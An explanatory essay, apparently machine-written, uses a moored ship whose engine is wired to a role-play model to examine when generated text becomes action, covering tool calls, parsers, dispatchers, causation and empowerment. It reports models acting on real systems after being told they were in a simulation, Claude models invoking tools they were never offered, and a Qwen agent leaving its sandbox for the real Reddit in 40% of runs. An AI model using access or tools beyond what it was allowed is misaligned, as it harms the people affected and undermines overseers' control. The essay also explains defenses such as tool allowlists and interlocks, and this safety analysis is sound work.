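# If a role-play's text is wired to a real engine: when text generation acts on the world

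## What is the thought experiment?

In the thought experiment, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, directs a fictional scene. It narrates, supplies the characters' lines and decides what happens next. Somebody has connected its output to a real engine, so when the story calls for more speed, the engine speeds up. The question is whether the model has then done something in the world or has only produced text, as it would have with no engine connected.

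The case is invented and has no known author, but its parts are ordinary. Early in 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described language models that helped to control robots and drones, and one that sent commands to robotic machines for chemical synthesis. According to CSET, the software that interprets a model's text as commands and carries them out can be quite simple. In 2026 several models acted on real computer systems after their operators had told them they were in a simulation, which gave the puzzle some practical relevance.

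### The ship and its four cases

A training ship is tied up at the quay. One evening, a cadet on board is doing a role-play with a language model. The cadet plays the captain of a patrol ship chasing a smuggler's boat that is getting away. The model is the role-play director, which means it narrates the scene and decides what happens. The cadet types that the smuggler must not reach the headland, and the director writes, "Full ahead."

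That line is right for the story, but on a real bridge it is an order to the engine room for full power forwards. If the ship is still tied to a quay, this is close to the worst order anyone could give, because the ship may snap its ropes and hit whatever is in front of it.

The result depends on where the two words go. In the screen case, they go only to the cadet's display. In the crew case, they also appear in the engine room, where a human engineer may take them for an order from the bridge, or may look out at the quay and dismiss them. In the simulator case, software turns the words into a throttle setting for a simulated engine of the kind trainees use, and a virtual ship starts to move. In the live case, the same software sends the same setting to the ship's own engine, and the propeller turns.

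The director's output is identical in all four cases, token for token, and the example depends on that. It also needs the input to be identical. If the instructions in the live case mentioned a real engine and those in the screen case didn't, anyone could put the whole puzzle down to the difference in instructions. So suppose that the model receives the same text every time, including a rule that engine orders stand on a line of their own in fixed wording. Nothing in that text tells a quay from a screen. (The match holds only up to the fateful line. Afterwards the simulator or the real engine may send readings back, and the four stories can part.)

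The word "engine" can also mean a game engine, the software that runs a video game's world, and this second meaning can make the puzzle look easier than it is. A role-play wired to a game engine moves only a simulated ship, so it is a version of the simulator case. Someone who pictures a game engine instead of a diesel engine will find the whole matter harmless.

### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". The model takes in a text, called the prompt, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-word string that should continue with "Berlin". A good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much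 smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the chance of each possible next token given the n tokens so far. Software builds a reply one token at a time by drawing a token from that distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again on the longer text.

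The probability of a whole line is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the text before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Full" has a probability of 0.4 after the cadet's message, "ahead" has a probability of 0.9 after "Full", and the full stop has a probability of 0.5 after "Full ahead". The line "Full ahead." then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. In about 82 of every 100 runs, the same director with the same prompt would write something else, perhaps "Half ahead." or "Hard to starboard." The example assumes that sampling produces the same line in all four cases.

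Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the particular sample that a decoding policy, the rule for picking tokens, takes from it. Strictly, the trained network outputs a list of probabilities, not a sentence. Anyone who says that a model "only produces text" is therefore already counting some surrounding software, the part that picks the tokens, as part of the model.

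A language model comes to play a part mostly through its prompt. Shanahan and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a preamble sets the scene like a script, sample dialogue shows how each party speaks, and the model continues in the same style. Role-play in this sense means continuing a text in which a character has lines to deliver. Commercial models have also had further training. Lin points out that this training alters the same weights (the network's learned numbers) that hold the model's knowledge, and so shifts the probabilities towards replies that human raters prefer. The model still generates these replies by predicting the next token at each step.

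### Harness, tool call, actuator

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, defines a model on its own as something that takes in text and puts out text, with no memory between calls and no loop. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which feeds it text, reads its output and runs its tool calls. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but the broader sense is common and precise enough for the ship example.

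A tool call is a request for other software to do something, written by a model in an agreed format. In the stock example from OpenAI's *function calling* guide, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model returns a request for a function named get_weather with "Paris" as its argument. The application runs the function and sends the result back, and the model then writes its sentence about the temperature. The format can be elaborate, but OpenAI also supports tools that accept free text, so even two words on their own line can be a tool call if the developers of the harness have decided to treat them as one.

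An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical change, such as the throttle valve that lets more fuel through. Lin lists actuators among the things that builders sometimes attach to a model, along with search systems and safety filters. In his working model of such a product, the system either sends the finished output to the user's interface or interprets it as a tool call. The first happens in the screen case and the second in the live case. In the crew case, the engineer's hand serves as the actuator.

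### Only text, or behaviour?

People raised this puzzle before they had the tools to build the system it describes. In *how would a language model become goal directed*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum from when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, one reply suggested five ways a language model might come to show goal-directed behaviour, including by imitating somebody who has goals. The asker objected that imitation "implies a jump by the language model from outputting text to having behavior", and that this jump was what needed explaining. Months later, another reader asked whether anyone had explained it yet. In 2026 the asker wrote that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how people could turn language models into agents.

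That describes a change of mind but gives no argument for it. The thread also confuses whether a model has goals with whether its output moves anything. The ship's propeller turns whether or not anything on board has the goal of catching a smuggler. Still, the asker was right to question the jump. There are two opposed views of it, and both are stronger than their slogans suggest.

On one view, a text predictor produces output but has no behaviour. The best argument for this view comes from the four cases. In the screen case and the live case, the model receives the same tokens and produces the same probabilities, and the draw picks the same words. One ship strains at her ropes and the other lies still only because the wiring differs, so the movement belongs to the wiring, and it is wrong to say that the model ran the engine in one case and only wrote text in the other. The people who build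 these systems sometimes describe them this way. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for programmers, says that the model "never runs anything on its own", and that it can describe an action such as sending an email but only a tool can perform it.

The opposing view is that output counts as behaviour when something executes it. Its defenders can point to nerve impulses. An impulse on its way to the arm is only a signal, and if the nerve is cut the arm stays still, but nobody concludes that people produce only impulses and no behaviour. On this view, whether a signal counts as behaviour depends on what it is connected to. Computer scientists have long described software this way. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward, an agent is a function that takes in an observation and returns an action. Hugging Face's glossary notes that for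 language models the actions are typically tool calls. Its example is the command "touch foo.txt", a piece of text that creates a new file when a computer runs it.

Lin states this side's view most concisely: "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not." His evidence is GeneGPT, a language model that researchers connected to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. These scores show that what surrounds a model can change what the whole system can do, but they don't establish whether the model or the whole system is doing it. Lin himself asks people to make claims about the deployed system, including its tools and decoding policy, and not about the predictor alone.

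*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) challenges the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor" with an argument about levels of description. A language model's internal operations are all arithmetic, so one could equally call it just a number cruncher. Most people would find that description too low-level, because it omits the task the arithmetic serves, which is to predict a word. The paper argues that "predicts a word" is too low-level for similar reasons. This is a fair reply to the slogan, but it is less relevant to the ship because it concerns what a model is. Someone who holds the only-text view can accept that a model is very sophisticated and still maintain that the wiring moved the propeller.

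Part of the dispute is over what "it" means in "it only produces output". If "it" means the trained network, the claim is true but not very informative. If "it" means the network together with its harness and throttle valve, then it clearly behaves, as a thermostat does. Anthropic's page shows how easy it is to switch between the two meanings, because the page also says that the model determines when and how to call the tools. The remaining dispute is over whether the whole system's movement can be attributed to the model, and here the executed-output view has difficulties of its own. In the crew case, an engineer who obeys the line has executed it too, which raises the question of whether his hand on the throttle is part of the model's behaviour. The simulator also executes the line, but the only result is that some numbers change.

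Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records all the model's outputs and the results it got back, from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, a booking program may output a message that it has booked a flight, but the tester checks the database for a reservation. In the ship scenario, the transcript is the same up to the director's line, after which four outcomes are possible.

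### Cause, meaning and blame

"Did the model move the ship?" combines three questions, and much of the disagreement comes from answering one with reasons that apply to another.

The first question is about cause: what chain of events led from the cadet's keyboard to the propeller, and would the propeller have stayed still if the model had sampled "Stop engines" instead? Engineers can settle this with logs and a wiring diagram. The second question is about meaning. Inside the story, "Full ahead" is a fictional captain's order to a fictional engine room, and it isn't obvious that it becomes a real order when software treats it as one. The third question is who is to blame. Candidates include the cadet who typed, the company that trained the model, and whoever connected the game to the throttle.

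Whether words caused the ship to move, whether they were meant as an order, and whether anyone is to blame are separate questions. A rat that gnaws through a cable and starts the engine has caused the movement, but it meant nothing by it and can't be blamed. A captain who calls "Full ahead" into a dead intercom has given a meaningful order but moved nothing. An owner who leaves the story wired to the engine for a month has done something blameworthy even if, by luck, no character asks for speed and the ship never moves. So the director's words may have turned the propeller even if they were fiction, and if they did turn it, it doesn't follow that the model, or anyone in particular, is at fault. Shanahan and colleagues hold that such systems only play roles, but add that this would be little consolation to someone who had lost real money.

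## How does a line of generated text become a movement of an engine?

Whether the director's line caused the propeller to turn depends on the path between them. In the live case, a short path runs from the sampled tokens through a parser, a format check, a dispatcher and an engine controller to the throttle, and a sensor reading comes back the other way. The story in the model's input gives it some evidence that "Full ahead" is fiction. Nothing on the path has information about the ropes that hold the ship to the quay.

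### From token to throttle

The model's part ends once software has sampled the line "Full ahead." In most products, the model's input also includes a text description of each available tool. OpenAI explains that its software inserts these descriptions into the developer's instructions. According to Anthropic, the model receives the description and later the result, but never the code that runs the tool. The prompt for the ship's director contains no tool description, only the rule about engine orders.

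The parser reads the finished text. It finds the fixed wording alone on a line and writes out a request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three fields for such a request: a unique identifier, the name of the tool and the input for it. An invented one for the ship could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "order_07",
  "name": "set_engine",
  "input": { "direction": "ahead", "power_percent": 100 }
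}
```

In most current products, the model writes the request in this form, and the parser just extracts it from the reply. Either way, the request has no field for the smuggler or the headland, so everything that made the line fiction remains only in the transcript.

The harness then checks the request against a schema, a written description of what a valid request must contain. For the ship, this could allow "ahead" or "astern" as the direction and a whole number from 0 to 100 as the power. A request for 140% fails, as does one with "flat out" in place of the number. OpenAI advises developers to design schemas that can't express an impossible order. Its example of a bad schema gives a light separate "on" and "off" settings, which would let a model switch on both. The ship's request passes because full power ahead is a valid order for a ship at sea.

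When a request fails the check, the model may correct it and try again. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to other software, treats an out-of-range value as an error that the model should see so that it can make the correction. A director that asked for 140% might therefore ask for 100% a few seconds later.

A valid request goes to the dispatcher, which looks up the code for "set_engine" and runs it with real permissions. These may come from a password, or just from a connection to the same network as the engine. They belong to the harness and are the same whether the request came from a chase scene or an engineer's test. The dispatcher's settings also contain the address to send the order to. In the simulator case, this is the address of a virtual engine, so a technician could switch to the live case by editing one line.

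The engine controller is a small computer beside the engine. It receives "ahead, 100%" from a sender with the right credentials, converts this into a target speed for the propeller shaft and opens the throttle until the measured speed matches the target. The throttle valve receives only a signal for how far to open. The controller has readings such as shaft speed, temperature and oil pressure, which may be much the same whether or not the ship is moored.

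Then a sensor measures, say, 118 revolutions per minute. The harness turns the number into a sentence, "Engine ahead, 118 rpm", adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The director may now write that the deck shudders and the patrol ship gains on the smuggler. For the model, the reading is more text in the same stream as the story, and a simulated engine could have produced the same sentence. The ship's speed through the water would be more informative, since a moored ship can run its engine at full power without moving. But the model gets that reading only if somebody has decided to send it. The harness repeats this process as long as the model's replies contain tool calls, so one message from the cadet can lead to several engine orders.

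### Which words move the engine?

The ship's owner could have chosen a different parser. A phrase-search parser scans all the director's prose for commands on a list and sends a request whenever it finds one. A structured parser ignores the prose and accepts only requests in the format shown above. The table gives five passages from the same story. In the first and last, the director also writes a structured request for full power. In the other three, it writes only prose.

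| What the director writes | Phrase-search parser | Structured parser |
|---|---|---|
| "Full ahead!" the captain called. (With a request) | Engine moves | Engine moves |
| The mate read from the log: "03:10, captain ordered full ahead." | Engine moves | Engine stays still |
| "I won't give full ahead with our ropes on the quay," said the captain. | Engine moves | Engine stays still |
| She remembered her father calling full ahead on the night he lost the boat. | Engine moves | Engine stays still |
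| "Give her everything she's got!" (With a request) | Engine stays still | Engine moves |

The phrase-search parser gets only the first passage right. Its worst mistake is on the refusal, where the engine does what the character has just decided against. A programmer could make it skip sentences that contain "not" or "won't", but then it would miss "Why are we not at full ahead?", which is practically an order when a captain says it. It would also still be wrong about the father in the fourth passage. Anthropic advises developers against this approach, saying that if they are writing a search pattern to pull a decision out of prose, "that decision should have been a tool call".

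The structured parser does better because it acts only on a separate request attached to the sentence, so the director can quote an order without giving one. It still can't detect fiction. If the director attaches a request every time its fictional captain wants more speed, the parser will accept every one.

The ship's rule, which moves the engine only when a fixed phrase appears on a line of its own, falls somewhere between the two. The engine doesn't respond when a character quotes, refuses or remembers the order in the middle of a sentence. But if a character finds an old logbook and the director sets out the page line by line, one of the lines may be "Full ahead", and the engine would respond even though the line only records an old order.

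Developers can also influence the format of a model's requests and how often it writes them. OpenAI's strict mode makes requests fit the schema reliably, while in the looser mode they may not fit. Another setting requires the model to call at least one tool. If that setting is on and "set_engine" is the only tool, the director has to send an engine order even when describing a sunset.

### A director wired to a game

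Some role-play directors already have a working command channel, though it controls only a game. Ian Bicking built one for *Intra*, a text adventure in which a language model narrates while ordinary code stores certain facts, such as which room the player is in and whether a door is locked. He wanted some things to be true regardless of what the story seemed to need. In a game without stored facts, the model can mention a mysterious sound behind a door, but what made the sound is undecided until the player opens the door.

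The game handles a player's message in two steps. First, the model rewrites the message to contain only what the player attempts. "Open the door" becomes an attempt to open the door, and a message saying that two other characters get into a disagreement becomes an attempt to provoke one. Then the model receives the situation, the attempt and a dice roll, and works through a list of questions about whether the action is possible, how hard it is and what would follow.

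Usually the reply only continues the story and changes no stored fact. In the first room, though, the model has instructions to add a particular tag to its reply if the player unlocks the door. The game's code reads the tag and opens the way to the next room. If the model described the door swinging open but left out the tag, the player would still be locked in.

Bicking put tags in the prose instead of using tool calls, which seems to go against Anthropic's advice. He wanted the game to run on cheap models, many of which were bad at tool calls, and he thought that even good models lost some of their wider intelligence when making them. He expected this to change within a year. His tags are a compromise, because they appear within the narration but have a fixed form that a character is unlikely to say by accident. A mistaken tag in *Intra* unlocks a door too early, a mistake most game designers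 could accept.

### From household plans to routine calls

In 2022, turning a model's text into commands that a machine would accept was still a research problem. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked language models to plan chores in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions such as walking and opening. Each model saw one worked example before writing a plan for a new task. Human raters accepted about 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model, compared with 70% of plans that people had written in the simulator's restricted format, but only about 8% of the GPT-3 plans would run in the simulator.

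Some steps had the wrong form, such as "I first walk to the bedroom" where the simulator needed "walk to" and a place. Others used words it didn't recognise, such as "microwave the chocolate milk". Still others were ambiguous, such as "open TV" instead of "switch on TV".

Huang and colleagues added a way to translate the planner's phrases into steps the simulator allowed. They used a second language model to turn each of the 47,522 allowed steps into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same with each phrase the planner wrote, and chose the allowed step with the most similar vector. They measured similarity with cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. They then added the chosen step to the prompt, so that the planner continued from a step the simulator could carry out.

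For Codex, a model trained on computer code, the share of plans that would run rose from 18% to 79%, but the share that raters accepted fell from 65% to 55%. The translator worked poorly on steps that combined several actions, and some plans ended too soon.

A translator of this kind would be risky on the ship, because it can find a closest command for any phrase, even one that matches none of them well. "Never again full ahead" may well be closer to "full ahead" than to "stop engines". Huang and colleagues partly guarded against this with a minimum score, below which the program ended the plan instead of choosing a bad match. Their experiment also covered only part of the path from text to engine, since they assumed that some other controller would carry out each movement, and their models got no readings back.

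In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had models write thoughts and actions, and after each action outside software sent back an observation for the model to read. They expanded the set of possible actions, A, to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all language. A thought is an action in L that "does not affect the external environment". The model writes both kinds of text in the same way, and only the software that receives them treats them differently. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, which had learned from demonstrations or rewards.

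*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the reason for this success, attributing it to the similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt the results. That is a serious objection to claims about the model's planning, but it doesn't affect the loop, which passes an action to the software whether the plan behind it is good or bad.

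In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to call tools in the middle of a sentence. The model writes a request, then an arrow that marks where the result should go. At the arrow, the software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes. In one example, about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, the model requests a calculator to divide 400 by 1,400, gets 0.29 back and continues with "29%".

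A model that "only predicts text" can still use tools, because it can learn to use them by predicting text. To train the model, the researchers had it suggest tool calls at many points in ordinary documents, ran the calls, and kept those that made the next words easier to predict. Specifically, they kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is the minimum improvement required. They then trained the model on the documents with these calls included, and it learned to use the tools.

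Some of the behaviour also came from the surrounding software. In tests, Schick and colleagues had the program start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if another token was more likely. For comparison, they ran the same trained model with the marker's probability set to zero, and it made no calls.

By 2026 all of this was ordinary. The Model Context Protocol gives programs a common way to list tools, call one by name and get back a result. Its maintainers' release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic launched the protocol, so it isn't neutral, but the download figures make the description plausible. The specification requires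 servers to validate every input and recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

### A function the model was never offered

A harness usually gives the model a list of tools it can request, but the dispatcher may also run tools that aren't on the list. In *The unauthorized tool call problem*, an article for the company Answer.AI, Czapla (2026) described a chat in which Claude 4.5 called a function for adding notes to a document, though he hadn't offered it that function. The model invented the arguments, and a new note appeared.

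He then reproduced the problem on purpose. He offered Claude Opus 4.6 one tool, for reading web pages, but the dispatcher looked up function names in a larger collection that included one called "read_secret". He told the model it could use "read_secret" and then asked it to do so. The model wrote the call and the dispatcher ran it. In another test, he offered a Claude model only a tool for listing issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model obtained his email address through a different function.

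These tests show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. For the "read_secret" test, Czapla switched off a check that his software library normally makes, and the function only printed a warning. Small changes to the message also mattered. When he added an exclamation mark, the same model replied that it had no such tool. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made a forbidden call in about half of his attempts.

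Czapla's remedy is one line of code that compares the name in each call with the list of offered tools and blanks out any name that isn't on it. An error message for unknown tools wouldn't have helped, because the dispatcher could find the functions. OpenAI's sample dispatcher similarly names each permitted function and raises an error for anything else. Czapla found that strict output formats also tend to block the forbidden name, though the model may then put its request inside a permitted call. In his example, the web-page tool receives "read_secret" as if it were an address.

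On the ship, the director's list might contain only a tool for sounding the horn, while the dispatcher could run anything on the bridge computer. If the story called for speed and the model guessed the name "set_engine", the engine would start. An inspector who read only the tool list would not see that the model could start the engine.

### A standard for physical machines

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released its Model Hardware Standard as a research preview (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). The standard extends this kind of connection to laboratory and factory equipment. It builds on the Model Context Protocol and works with other companies' models as well as Claude. Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's devices from the usual weeks or months to hours or minutes.

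The central part is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. It reduces the device's functions to simple commands such as "read", to get a temperature, and "write", to set one. For the ship, "read" could return the shaft speed and "write" could set the power to 100%. The driver also produces a reference file for the model that lists what the device can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply. Users can add facts in plain language that might not be clear from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm.

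A reference file like this would change the thought experiment. The director's prompt would now describe an engine, so the live case would no longer have the same input as the screen case. The live case could still match the simulator case if somebody gave the virtual engine the same description. The safety limits wouldn't necessarily protect the ship. A maximum shaft speed protects the engine, but full ahead can be within that maximum while the ship is still moored. Stopping the ship would take an interlock connected to the ropes.

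Models are often too slow to control a machine step by step, so the standard also lets them write a series of driver commands into a code file, which then runs without further reasoning by the model. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, looked at the beam through a camera and repeated this until it had worked out how the adjustments behaved. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The model finishes writing such a script before the machine starts to move, so if the ship's director wrote one for the whole chase, the engine could carry on after the cadet closed the chat.

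The most precise result comes from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers. Its lasers must stay locked to an exact frequency, and they sometimes lose the lock. An AI agent using the standard developed a controller that recovered the lock 99.3% of the time without human help. That figure is for the finished controller, so it doesn't measure how reliably a model would recover the lock by choosing each adjustment itself. It also comes from Anthropic's own account of a partner's work, and the task is narrow and its success easy to measure.

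Anthropic acknowledges that the standard doesn't yet work with equipment that lacks a programming interface. It also says that Claude learns about the physical world from text and images, and that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the errors had a physical cause and weren't software bugs. A ship's director could make the same mistake if its readings showed full power but no speed, and report a broken sensor when the ropes holding the ship were about to snap.

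## When does generating text count as acting on the world?

In the live case, the director's line turns the propeller because five conditions hold together:

1. The text has a form that the receiver recognises.
2. The receiver treats it as an order.
3. The receiver has the authority to carry it out.
4. A real engine is connected.
5. Nothing in between reliably stops the order.

The receiver here is the parser and dispatcher, though a person can also be a receiver. If any one of the five elements is missing, the engine keeps idling.

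### Removing one condition at a time

If the director misspells the order as "Full ahed" or writes it in French, the cadet may still understand it, but the parser finds no match. The parser matches only the form that the programmers chose, regardless of whether a reader understands the order.

A program can recognise an order and respond to it without carrying it out. A subtitle program, for example, could pick out "Full ahead" every time and just put it in capitals.

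Authority is missing if the dispatcher's password has expired. The engine controller then discards the order, even though the order itself is valid, because it no longer accepts that sender. Authority here means what the machine permits. Even if the owner has forbidden everyone to start the engine that evening, a dispatcher with a working password can still start it, and so can someone using a stolen one.

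Replacing the real engine with a virtual one turns the live case into the simulator case. The text still changes something in the world, because the simulator and the cadet's display are real hardware. All text generation has physical effects of this kind. If they were enough to count as acting on the world, every word processor would be doing so, and the question would be pointless. It's more useful to ask whether the text acted on a particular thing, here the ship's engine.

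Finally, an interlock could block the throttle while any mooring rope is still fastened. Unlike a password requirement, it depends on the state of the ship rather than on who is asking. It also has to be reliable, because an interlock that fails one time in ten leaves the director with a one-in-ten chance of moving the ship.

Only one of the five conditions, the one about form, concerns the text itself. The owner, the programmers and the electrician determine the others, usually before the story starts. But if the bridge computer stores the engine password in a readable file, and the director has a tool for reading files, the model may be able to obtain the missing authority itself.

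### What feedback adds

None of the five conditions requires the engine to send back a reading. A director that receives no readings can still move the engine, just as a person can throw a stone with their eyes shut. But it can't adjust its orders based on their results, and those results depend on things it has no information about.

Suppose the story calls for the propeller shaft to turn at 60 revolutions per minute. If the director orders half power without a speed reading, the shaft could turn at anything from 50 to 70, depending on the load. With a reading after each order, the director can steer towards 60 by asking for a little more or less power, and correct the speed again if the load changes.

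The result the director can steer towards may not be the one the story is about. The shaft speed comes from a sensor, but the distance to the smuggler is whatever the director last wrote, so no amount of real power will close the gap. If the smuggler always stays just ahead, the director could keep requesting full power until the fuel runs out.

### Changing only the text

On interventionist accounts of causation, a standard approach in philosophy and statistics, X causes Y if changing X alone, from outside, would change Y. These accounts owe much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether the line caused the ship's movement, one would change only the text and see whether the engine's state changes.

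Let T be the line that reaches the parser and R the speed of the propeller shaft half a minute later. The text has a causal effect on the engine if, for example,

P(R | do(T = "Full ahead.")) ≠ P(R | do(T = "Stop engines."))

P(R | T = t) is the probability of each possible shaft speed, given that somebody has observed the text t. Pearl's do-operator, do(T = t), means that somebody has set the text to t, overriding whatever normally determines it, and has left everything else alone. P(R | do(T = t)) is the probability of each speed given that intervention.

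The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. Its reading helps predict storms because atmospheric pressure affects both the dial and the weather. But moving the dial by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm.

The ship's equivalent is an engine log that prints "Full ahead" whenever the throttle opens fully. Anyone reading the log can infer that the engine is at full power, but typing those words into it has no effect on the engine. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, recounts a similar contrast from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, between a shopper's list and one that a detective makes while following the shopper. When a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket, but the detective changes the list, which is a record like the engine log.

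A technician could test whether the text moves the engine by replacing the director's line just before it reaches the parser. For the test to be clean by Woodward's requirements, the technician's choice alone must determine the text. The swap must not affect the engine by another route, as it would if plugging in a laptop jolted the controller. The technician must not choose "Full ahead" because an engineer is already reaching for the throttle, since the engineer would then explain both the text and the movement. Other causes of the engine's movement, such as the fuel supply, must stay as they were.

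The size of the effect is the difference between the results of two settings in the same circumstances. If "Full ahead." gives 118 revolutions per minute in the live case and "Stop engines." gives 0, the effect is 118. In the screen case it is 0, because the ship's engine does the same thing whichever line appears. In the simulator case it is 0 for the real engine and 118 for the virtual one. When results vary by chance, the effect is the difference between their averages, so an engineer who obeys at random half the time reduces it to 59.

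This test also answers the best argument for the only-text view, that one ship moves and another doesn't only because the wiring differs. That comparison changes only the wiring, so it proves that the wiring is a cause but can't rule out the text as another. If the wiring stays live and the text changes, the engine's state changes too. The text and the wiring are both causes of the movement, along with the fuel, the cadet's message and the random draw that picked this line over the others.

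Some philosophers hold stricter causal process theories, on which an unbroken physical process must carry energy, momentum or something similar from cause to effect. The director's line supplies almost none of the engine's energy, which comes from the fuel, and the throttle arguably just removes an obstruction. But if that means the director's line isn't a cause, then a captain's hand on the throttle isn't one either, which seems hard to accept.

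Interventionist accounts avoid this problem, but they count more things as causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gardener's failure to water a plant can be a cause of its death on these accounts. Likewise, if the ship were already at full power and the director left out a "Stop engines" that would have halted it, the omission would be a cause of the collision.

### How much influence does the director have?

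The causal test compares two lines at a time. Empowerment measures the influence available through all of them together. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register:

empowerment = max I(A; S), over all choices of p(a)

A is the action, S is the later state and p(a) is how often the agent takes each action. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Klyubin and colleagues took S to be the agent's own sensor reading, but their definition also allows other variables downstream of the actions, so S can be the state of the ship's engine.

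Suppose that the engine is idling and the director must send exactly one of four orders: slow ahead, full ahead, slow astern or full astern. (If it could also stay silent, a perfect wire would give it five outcomes to choose from, and log₂ 5 is about 2.32 bits.)

| Between the text and the engine | What the engine may do | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect wire | Any of the four movements | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
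| An interlock that refuses both "full" orders | Slow ahead, slow astern or idle | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| An engineer who obeys at random half the time | Any of the four movements, or idle | ½ × 2 = 1 bit |
| A cut wire | Idle | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

The interlock's figure of 1.58 bits is a maximum, and reaching it depends on how often the director gives each order. If the director used the four orders equally often, the engine would run slow ahead a quarter of the time, run slow astern a quarter of the time and idle the other half, which comes to only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58, the director has to give the two refused orders a combined third of the time, so that the three outcomes occur equally often.

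*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent has 100 actions and 99 of them have the same effect. Using all 100 equally often yields less than a tenth of a bit. But the agent can still choose freely between two outcomes, and the maximum correctly gives it one bit.

With the unreliable engineer, the engine moves half the time, and from its movement we can tell exactly which order the director sent, which is 2 bits of information. The rest of the time it idles and we learn nothing about the order, so the average is 1 bit.

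All these figures measure what the director could do, regardless of what it writes. A director that answers every message with "Full ahead" still has 2 bits of empowerment through a perfect wire, though its orders carry no information because they never vary.

Feedback can raise empowerment but can't lower it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares choosing all actions in advance with observing the state between actions. An agent that observes can ignore what it sees and follow a fixed series of actions, so it has at least as much influence as an agent that chooses them all in advance.

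In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used records of models playing text games, browsing websites and calling tools to estimate how much information a model's choices of action carried about later states.

One of their experiments supports the condition about authority. They altered an online shop's administration site so that the model had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the estimation method.) The model typed text into a form either way, but the valid details gave it access to much more of the site.

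### Why influence isn't harm

Empowerment measures how many outcomes a sender can choose between, not how bad they are, so a more dangerous arrangement can score lower. Suppose the wire to the ship's engine can carry only "Stop engines" and "Full ahead", with no interlock. That is 1 bit, less than the 1.58 bits that remain with the interlock. But "Full ahead" is the order most likely to wreck the ship at her berth, and the interlock would have blocked it.

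The measure doesn't track success either. In one test by Song and colleagues, the model Qwen was supposed to work on a sandboxed copy of Reddit, but in 40% of its runs it went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit. It did badly at its tasks, yet the variety of pages it reached raised its empowerment score. In another test, smaller models invented invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages also raised their scores.

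Empowerment depends on the choice of S, so a figure for a model's influence means little unless we say what the model is influencing. If the ship's wire were cut but the harness returned a different error for each of the four orders, the director would have 2 bits of empowerment over its own prompt and none over the engine. In the simulator case, it has 2 bits over the virtual engine and none over the real one.

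### Does the harness act instead of the model?

Someone could still object that the harness acts, not the model, because the harness runs the command and the model only supplies text. The earlier comparison with nerve impulses answers this up to a point, since nobody would say that the muscle raised the arm and the person didn't.

Davidson (1971), in *Agency*, deals with a similar worry about pointing a finger. To point, a person contracts certain muscles, and perhaps makes something happen in the brain first. Davidson accepts this but argues that doing something that causes one's finger to move is moving one's finger, so the pointing is not a further event that the person merely brings about.

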